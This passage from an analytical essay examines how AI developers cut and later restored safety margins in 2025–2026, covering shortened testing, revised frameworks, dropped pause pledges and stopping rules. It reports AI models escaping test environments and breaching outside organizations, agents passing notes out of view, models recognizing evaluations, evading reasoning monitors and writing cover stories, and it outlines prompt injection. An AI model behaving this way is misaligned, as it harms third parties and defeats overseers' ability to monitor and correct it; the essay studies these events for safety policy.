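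The 2025 statement discussed GPT-2, a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. According to Nolan's *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (2025), OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but withheld the full version because it feared misuse. It gave a few news outlets limited access to a demonstration. Many researchers thought the company was exaggerating the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI then released a partial version and, some months later, the full model.

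In 2025 OpenAI said it had treated weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power" because it used to believe AI would advance in a sudden leap. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes another version of the passage that calls the caution "disproportionate".

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the release, objected that the company had released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one, so the release was an early case of iterative deployment. He said none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden leap. He also worried that, under the new account, people would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to stop a release. Thiokol's engineers faced a similar burden of proof on the night before *Challenger*'s launch.

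Brundage's argument is stronger, because a harmless release is weak evidence that caution was excessive. If OpenAI's staff had put the chance of serious misuse at 5 percent, their precautions would have looked unnecessary afterwards 19 times out of 20, even if they were worth a few months' delay. Still, a company that never revised its fears would learn nothing from its releases. Jack Clark, who worked on policy at OpenAI at the time, later stressed how hard it is to predict the timing, scale and severity of harms. In a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Clark calls this a big problem for anyone who uses imagined risks to justify present policy.

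### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to examine o3, its newest model, compared with the six months they had spent on GPT-4. People involved said the tests were less thorough and had too few resources, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

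Testing time matters because some dangers take a while to find. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* cites one person's account that testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into their work. Testers with only a week would have had to find them about eight times as fast.

OpenAI replied that it needed less time because it had automated some of its tests. This is a fair answer for tests that people already know how to run, since a computer can repeat them overnight, but it is less convincing for dangers nobody has thought of, which testers find by exploring. OpenAI said experts would continue to carry out slower "deep dives" alongside the automated tests.

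OpenAI had promised to check whether people could make a model more dangerous by training it further, for example on specialized biological data. The *Financial Times* also reported that the company had apparently done so only with older, less capable models. Some testers received unfinished versions of a model, though OpenAI said these were nearly identical to the final ones.

The people who spoke to the newspaper blamed competition with Meta, Google and xAI, as well as customer demand. One of them said, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important". An earlier case also suggests that OpenAI put its schedule ahead of safety testing. In 2024 it reportedly sent out invitations to the launch party for its model GPT-4o before the safety team had run its tests.

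Outsiders also had less time to check the results. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that OpenAI launched its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and its GPT-4.1 model that April without first publishing a safety report for either. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 did not need a report because it was not a "frontier" model, meaning one of the most advanced.

### Looser thresholds

OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in the same month. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the company had previously said it would not release a model with more than a "medium" risk. The new rules allow the release of a model with "High" capability, one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. How much this weakened the standard depends on who decides what is sufficient. The company's leadership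 decides, after a group of OpenAI's safety leaders makes a recommendation.

The revision also removed persuasion, the risk that a model could manipulate people at scale, from the dangers OpenAI tests for before release. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI explains that the framework now covers risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. OpenAI would instead address persuasion through measures such as restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating misuse. One outside researcher told Goldman and Kahn that the change was reasonable because persuasion is hard to measure before release.

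The timing makes the change look less innocent. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that recent models had reached the "medium" level for persuasion. Under the old rule, any higher rating would have blocked their release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their models came closer to posing them.

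Under another new clause, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the framework had quietly dropped its requirement for safety tests of models that had been fine-tuned, or trained further. He was still glad that OpenAI had updated the document, and other experts praised its clearer risk categories.

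### Promises to pause

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, changed a more basic commitment when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Sabina Nong, a researcher at the Future of Life Institute, described the change in Krishan's *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026). An earlier version of the policy promised that Anthropic would pause on its own once its models crossed certain thresholds. Under the new version, Anthropic would consider pausing only if its competitors did the same.

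In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause. According to Nong, who led the collection of evidence for the index, OpenAI had attached conditions similar to Anthropic's, while Google DeepMind and Meta had abandoned their promises.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the reviewers share its concerns. The grades should therefore be treated with caution, but readers can check changes to published promises themselves. One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said in a comment on the institute's website that companies now plan to release systems even when it is demonstrably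 unsafe, but a weaker promise to pause does not by itself establish that they plan to do so.

Dropping a promise to pause at a threshold also differs from running fewer tests. It may not affect the models a company releases that month, but it removes a stopping rule. A company that rewrites this rule as its models approach the threshold may later cut margins that the rule would have protected.

There is a serious argument for making a pause conditional on other companies pausing too. If only the most careful company stops, it may lose customers and influence without removing the danger. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Krishan that people inside these companies "feel really trapped in this race". By mid-2026 neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had offered to stop first. Both had endorsed the option of a coordinated pause, but only if companies in several countries, including the United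 States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that others could verify.

### Safeguards inside the company

Companies also use and test models internally before giving outsiders access. In Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026), Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said that companies often run these models with important safeguards switched off. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged doing so in tests during which their models broke into other organizations' computer systems.

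Testers who want to know how well a model can hack need a version that will not refuse to try, so they have a reason to switch off some safeguards. But this does not justify switching off monitoring, which does not stop a model from showing what it can do. Anthropic's models were running without the filters and without the monitoring it uses on public versions.

It is unclear whether either company was ever stricter. Both may have tested their models this way for years. The margin would still have shrunk, as it does in the bridge example when a heavier truck crosses an unchanged bridge, because a practice that was safe with a model that could barely hack becomes dangerous with one that hacks well.

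A reported cut in staff is harder to assess. The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### Trust in agents

An AI agent is a model that acts on a user's behalf, for example by sending emails or running programs. Users can require it to ask before each action or let it proceed alone. In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that companies were increasingly trusting such systems without good grounds, and he used Vaughan's term "the normalization of deviance" to describe the trend. Willison (2025) quotes and endorses Rehberger's essay in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*.

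Rehberger starts from the fact that a language model's output is unreliable, especially when someone is trying to manipulate it. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent reads, and the agent may follow them. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so organizations gradually reduce human oversight or skip it because "it worked last time", mistaking the absence of a successful attack for good security.

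An invented example shows why the mistake is easy to make. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains hidden instructions from an attacker, and half of these attacks succeed. An assistant that handles 500 emails then has about a 98 percent chance of causing no harm, and its owner may well decide to let it act alone. If attacks later rise to one email in 100, the chance of handling another 500 emails without harm falls to about 8 percent. The owner could not have predicted this from early experience, because attacks were rare at the time.

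Rehberger describes a habit that spreads through many companies without any one decision or date, which makes it harder to verify than a change to a published rule. It is also the clearest case of past success leading to a smaller margin.

### Margins that grew

Companies have also added protections. When OpenAI revised its rules in April 2025, it loosened some and tightened others. It began requiring safeguards both during development and at release for any model with "Critical" capability, meaning the model could open up entirely new routes to severe harm. OpenAI also began to study other dangers, such as models that copy themselves or deliberately perform badly in tests, and promised separate reports on whether its safeguards work.

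The largest additions to safety margins came after bad news. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training and announced that it would apply safeguards earlier in development, increase monitoring and rewrite its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI insisted that it was not simply reacting to the breach. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the changes to both the breach and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have Critical capability in cybersecurity.

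OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that rating on 1 September and said the model required stronger safeguards, so a threshold the company had set more than a year earlier did affect what it had to do. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of their most advanced training runs before continuing them. It described a full safety case, of the kind other dangerous industries use, as a goal. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for each stage, from isolated test environments during research to filters and monitoring after release.

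*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring requires about 20 percent extra computing. The saving from trimming it would be as easy to measure as Alaska Airlines' saving on grease.

Governments enlarged some margins. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited its model GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government had asked for time to assess it. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict two of its models. OpenAI also published a second framework, which covers "harmful manipulation", to explain how it meets new Californian and European laws. It had stopped testing for a similar danger under its own framework in 2025, so the laws restored at least part of what it had removed.

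Other additions were still proposals in September 2026. Leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Bogen warned in Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026) that outside testers cannot change a company's behavior unless someone can require the company to fix the problems they find.

### Sorting the reasons

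The table sorts the main cuts by the reason the company gave or others reported. It leaves out the disputed change to OpenAI's preparedness team and companies' internal use of models, where nobody has shown that the rules became looser.

| Change | Reason given or reported | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| By April 2025: OpenAI tests new models for days instead of months | Testers cite rivals; OpenAI cites automated tests | Mainly competition |
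| April 2025: OpenAI releases GPT-4.1 without a safety report | It was not a frontier model | Better knowledge, if the label was right |
| April 2025: OpenAI stops testing for persuasion under its framework | The risk does not meet the new criteria | Better knowledge |
| April 2025: OpenAI allows the release of models with High capability | Safeguards can reduce the risk enough | Better knowledge |
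| April 2025: OpenAI may loosen its rules if a rival does | A rival's release may change the risks | Competition |
| April 2025: OpenAI no longer requires tests of fine-tuned models | None reported | Unknown |
| By December 2025: companies oversee agents less | Earlier output caused no harm, according to Rehberger | Past success |
| February 2026: Anthropic makes a pause depend on its rivals | The condition itself refers to competitors | Competition |
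| By June 2026: Google DeepMind and Meta drop promises to pause | None reported | Unknown |

Past success is the reported reason for only one of the nine changes, and a critic gave that reason. OpenAI came close to giving it when looking back on GPT-2, but it was commenting on its earlier caution and did not change a rule. Competition explains three changes, and companies can claim better knowledge as the reason for another three. Nobody gave cost as the main reason, although testers complained about a lack of resources, and automated tests probably save money as well as time.

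The count is rough because six of the nine changes concern OpenAI, which publishes a lot and attracts many reporters, and because some changes matter far more than others. Companies also have a motive to attribute a cut to better knowledge, which sounds more responsible than fear of losing customers. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it had learned a great deal from tests and outside experts, but in its announcement it cited no result showing that models were further from causing severe harm than it had thought. It mostly described a new judgment about which risks belong in the framework and how to control them.

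Judging by the reasons given, at most four of the nine changes can be read as experiments, and only the one about agents fits that reading closely. Success probably played a larger part than those reasons suggest. Competition gives a company a motive to shorten its tests, but managers must also believe that shorter tests are safe enough. If GPT-4o had caused a catastrophe after its hurried launch in 2024, OpenAI would have found it very hard to defend testing o3 for only a few days in 2025.

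The two explanations imply different responses to failure. If rivalry alone drove the cuts, a company should restore little of its margin after a failure while its competitors keep going. OpenAI restored a good deal of its margin in 2026 and used considerable computing power to do so, which suggests that bad results change its behavior. This evidence is not conclusive, because OpenAI had less reason than usual to fear that a rival would rush ahead. Anthropic disclosed similar incidents at about the same time, and all the leading companies came under closer scrutiny.

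## Whether AI releases meet the conditions for reasonable probing

After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic restored some of their protections and kept building stronger models. Whether that was reasonable depends on five conditions for probing. A warning should come before disaster, and people should learn of it promptly. Each step should be similar enough to earlier ones for past experience to apply. The possible loss should be limited and should fall on those who choose to take the risk. Those taking the risk should also decide in advance when to stop.

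### Warning before disaster

In 2026 both companies disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and entered other organizations' computer systems. A defender of continued development can call these incidents useful warnings. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen sensitive information in its first three cases, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). The company argued that developers test models before release "precisely because we don't yet know" what they can do, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

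The companies also learned from what happened. OpenAI at first treated the breach of Hugging Face mainly as a security problem. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that OpenAI later traced the breach to misalignment, because its models had resorted to strategies nobody wanted when trying to solve hard tasks. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, much as airlines learn from their competitors' accidents.

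A critic can reply that the companies had already crossed a limit, because test environments are meant to contain models and theirs had failed to. The incidents were closer to the shuttle's blow-by, in which gas got past the seal, than to erosion of the seal. Earlier signs had also gone unheeded. Gioino reports that OpenAI's agents had been passing notes to one another for months before the breach.

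Both descriptions are accurate, but they concern different limits. The companies had passed the limit of their ability to contain a model, and they had received a warning about the more distant limit at which a model could cause a catastrophe. The warning was fairly clear, but its value depends on whether there will be similar warnings with stronger models.

There is reason to doubt that AI releases will meet these conditions. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report it published with the model in November 2026, reports more signs than before that the model knew when it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Researchers told Mills (*AI employees sound alarm*, 2026) that the most advanced unreleased models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story for it.

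This could mislead testers. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of real tasks but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 80 percent of tests, testers will see misbehavior in 1 percent of them. If its successor misbehaves just as often in real tasks but recognizes 98 percent of tests, testers will see misbehavior in only 0.1 percent, and the successor will look ten times safer.

Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic put two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, through a simulation of one of its incidents. Both models took harmful actions substantially less often than the earlier Claude Mythos 5 had, but still at rates that Anthropic called concerning. Before each harmful action, the model stated that its environment was simulated.

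The models may have judged correctly that nobody could be hurt, since this was a simulation, and Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems. But the original incidents happened because models mistook real systems for part of a test, and a model that is harmless only when it knows its actions are real is dangerous whenever it makes that mistake.

AI development therefore meets the first condition for now, at least for agents that misbehave openly. The planner in the worked example could rely on the signal because it always appeared at the same distance from the limit. With AI, the signal may weaken as models become more capable, when developers will need it most.

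### How soon the results arrive

A warning helps only if someone notices it before taking the next step. The delays in 2026 ranged from minutes to months.

| Incident | When the company found it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earliest case, April | Late July, roughly three months later | 30 July |
| OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, July | After about a week | Mid-July, when Hugging Face reported a breach; OpenAI said on 21 July that its models had caused it |
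| Another escape at OpenAI, 20 September | After 15 minutes | 25 September |

Anthropic found its cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs, according to its account quoted in Willison (2026). Six of the runs, about 1 in 23,500, involved an incident, so a random check of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4 percent chance of finding at least one. Two of the three affected organizations had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the company disclosed a fourth case in September.

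Hugging Face reported the breach of its systems the week before OpenAI identified its own models as the cause, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). OpenAI had monitoring tools that might have raised the alarm sooner. The journalist Yang Chen reports in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not applied them to this test because it had underestimated the model. People often leave safeguards off when they expect no danger, and so lose the means of finding out that they were wrong.

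The September incident is the best evidence that companies can do better. A monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and alerted human reviewers three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper Beijing Business Today. That is much faster than a week. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch meant to stop the model failed.

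Problems are harder to detect quickly after release, because the company no longer controls the conditions in which people use the model. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can still watch for misuse and withdraw the model when a problem appears. It loses that option if it publishes the weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model, and people can copy the weights, share them and train the safeguards out of the model. Any later correction reaches only the people who choose to install it.

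Theft of a model's weights would have the same effect as publishing them, even if the company never meant to release the model. Developers therefore nearly meet the second condition where they closely monitor their own training and tests, but are further from meeting it elsewhere. They cannot meet it in any useful sense for published weights, because the weights cannot be recalled, whether a problem is found after three months or after one day.

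### Whether one model's record applies to the next

Companies can reasonably claim that successive models have much in common. Developers build a new model with many of the methods they used for the last one, and they can repeat old tests on it. Lessons from one incident can also improve the handling of the next, as OpenAI's faster detection of the second escape in September suggests. But that escape involved a later model and happened after OpenAI had strengthened its test environments with an earlier one in mind. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the upgrades had proved insufficient.

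How well experience with one release applies to the next depends partly on how much the models change between them, and those changes seem to be growing at Anthropic. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, placed staff inside the company for eleven weeks in 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times the earlier rate or as high as 3 times.

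Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a general index of AI capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI's own contribution to the research accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

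If the pace of progress doubled and Anthropic kept releasing models at the same intervals, each step would be about twice as large. Anthropic could keep the steps the same size by releasing twice as often, but it would then have half as long to test each model and discover its faults. Faster progress therefore makes either this condition or the previous one harder to meet. Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months. At the doubled pace, a company would make as much progress in that time as it used to make in six months.

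Even a precise figure for the pace of AI progress would not show how quickly danger grows. SafeOpt, the algorithm that tunes machines safely, needs an upper limit on how fast safety can change from one setting to the next. METR estimated average progress on tasks, but the danger may depend on one ability, such as evading a monitor, that improves much faster than average.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a later update from METR, found that the steps are also becoming harder to measure. In the Anthropic assessment, the company also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. This may be true, but the redaction leaves outsiders unable to check how large the steps are.

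Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that the faster pace means companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

On this evidence, one model's record is a fair guide to a modest revision of it but a poor guide to a much more capable successor. The record of public releases is an even weaker guide to the models companies keep in-house. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic, and some of them described unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale.

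### How large the loss is and who bears it

One step in a drug trial can, at worst, seriously harm a few patients. Many AI failures are similarly limited, since a company can withdraw a faulty assistant and compensate its customers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the harm from a failure at one step would not be limited in this way.

They argue that developers can watch AI systems fail and correct them as long as the systems are too weak to overpower humanity. Once a system is strong enough to do so, the developers' methods for controlling it must work the first time, because if they fail, nobody will be able to try again. Developers also cannot rehearse this step, because any system they can safely test is too weak to overpower them and so differs from the later system in the respect that matters most.

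If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the cost-benefit rule from the worked example implies that a planner should never start, because the planner has no warning and the possible loss is at least as large as the greatest possible gain.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, accepted that developers must get the critical attempt right the first time, but argued that they can learn a good deal from earlier experiments and failures. OpenAI also defends iterative deployment on the grounds that gradual release lets society prepare. If each model is only slightly stronger than the last, people will already have defenses, laws and experience suited to a very similar model.

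Amodei also rejects the idea that developers face a fixed chance of disaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that careful choices about training, safeguards and testing can make the risks very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but objects that Amodei gives no argument for the larger claim that developers can make the risks very small.

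The disagreement is about whether small steps in capability bring small steps in danger. Capability could grow gradually and danger still arrive suddenly, just as a prisoner who gets a little stronger each week will one day break down the cell door. Guards who see the door bend can reinforce it in time, but they won't see it bend if the prisoner has learned to push only when nobody is looking. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would successfully deceive them, and that many present methods would then stop working.

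The 2026 incidents give some support to Christiano's view. Models can misbehave seriously while still too weak to do irreparable harm, so there is a period in which developers can learn, but the incidents don't show how long it will last, and faster progress shortens it.

The argument about society's adaptation weakens as companies hold back their best models. People can adapt only to systems they encounter, and unreleased models caused the Hugging Face breach. Withholding a dangerous model from the public may well be right, but society will then eventually face a larger step than any the company took in private.

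The companies that decide which risks to take also bear only part of the possible loss. The organizations whose systems Anthropic's models entered had not agreed to take part in a test. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei supports keeping companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, but says liability alone would not ensure safety. He is right about its limits, because a company worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it, and nobody would be left to collect if humanity went extinct.

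Competition has the same effect. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

Developers can meet this condition for ordinary failures if courts make them pay for the harm, but they do not meet it for a catastrophe. Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong about how likely a catastrophe is, the loss would be enormous and would fall mostly on people who had no say in the release.

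### Whether anyone has fixed a stopping rule

Before its pause in August 2026, OpenAI already had a rule of this kind, which required safeguards during the development of models with Critical capability. Astra seemed likely to trigger that requirement. The company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* adds that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while smaller runs continued.

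The rule only partly explains the slowdown. Yang reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attributed it to accumulated observations rather than one decisive event. Some of the new protections went beyond what the framework required, and the company intended to revise the framework. Executives did not estimate how long the new procedures would delay the company's work. After the September escape, OpenAI paused again, decided not to restart the affected run, and said that further pauses were possible.

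Anthropic also paused some training over the summer. It moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In November, Amodei announced in his second essay that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and it would wait 14 days before using each new model in research on improving AI.

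| Measure in 2026 | What set it off | What ends it | Fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | A breach and signs of Critical capability | Two weeks for some models, new safeguards for the largest run | Partly |
| OpenAI's September pause | Another escape | No published date; the affected run will not restart | No |
| Anthropic's transfer of engineers | Its models' unauthorized actions | Each team meets security criteria | Only the end |
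| Anthropic's training delay | A decision to raise its own standards | At least six weeks, until January | No |
| Anthropic's release pause | Concern about misuse | Better misuse filters | No |
| Anthropic's wait before AI research | Any model that advances the frontier | 14 days | Yes, as an experiment |

Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the training delay. This is to Anthropic's credit, since in Starbuck and Milliken's account, organizations usually restore a margin only after something has gone wrong. Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

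The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thought its model slightly underestimated the effect. The effect is small mainly because other research continues during the delay, so the delayed run can start with better methods. Both judgments can be correct, because a six-week delay may hurt a company a good deal and still hardly change when dangerous AI arrives.

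The time gained is only one way to judge the delay, because Anthropic meant to use that time to improve alignment and protect the model's weights. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that pacing means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes. By that test, a delay until January is adequate if the model meets a clear standard by then, but the date alone wouldn't justify starting training.

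The 14-day wait is closer to a real rule, because it applies to every new frontier model. Its value depends on how quickly faults appear. Suppose a new model has a 10 percent chance of a serious hidden fault, and such faults appear at a constant rate, after a week on average. Then 14 days without one appearing reduce that chance to about 1.5 percent. If faults instead take 90 days on average, which is about how long Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed, the same 14 days reduce the chance only to 8.7 percent, and even 90 days without a fault appearing reduce it only to 3.9 percent.

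Amodei proposes that the law require an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that Anthropic's shorter wait would delay it by two weeks if the company kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, and so would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown.

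The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), comparing Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometers per hour to 85. The comparison fits if the fog hides the edge completely, because the slower car still goes over, only later. If the driver can see even a few meters ahead, speed matters a great deal. The case for slowing down therefore depends on the same warnings that models may be learning to conceal.

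A threshold fixed in advance also does little if the company does not recognize that it has crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, basing this on its expectations for future models.

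AI companies therefore only partly meet the last condition. They have a few rules and have shown they will stop particular runs. But they can rewrite the rules, and they mostly judge for themselves whether a rule applies. Amodei would let the government block training or release when the risk to the public is unacceptable, which would take the final decision away from the company.

He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't name a result that would persuade it. NASA was also willing to stop flights for a fault that clearly threatened the vehicle. Its managers did not consider the O-rings such a fault before *Challenger* was lost, even when Thiokol's engineers argued against launching in the cold.
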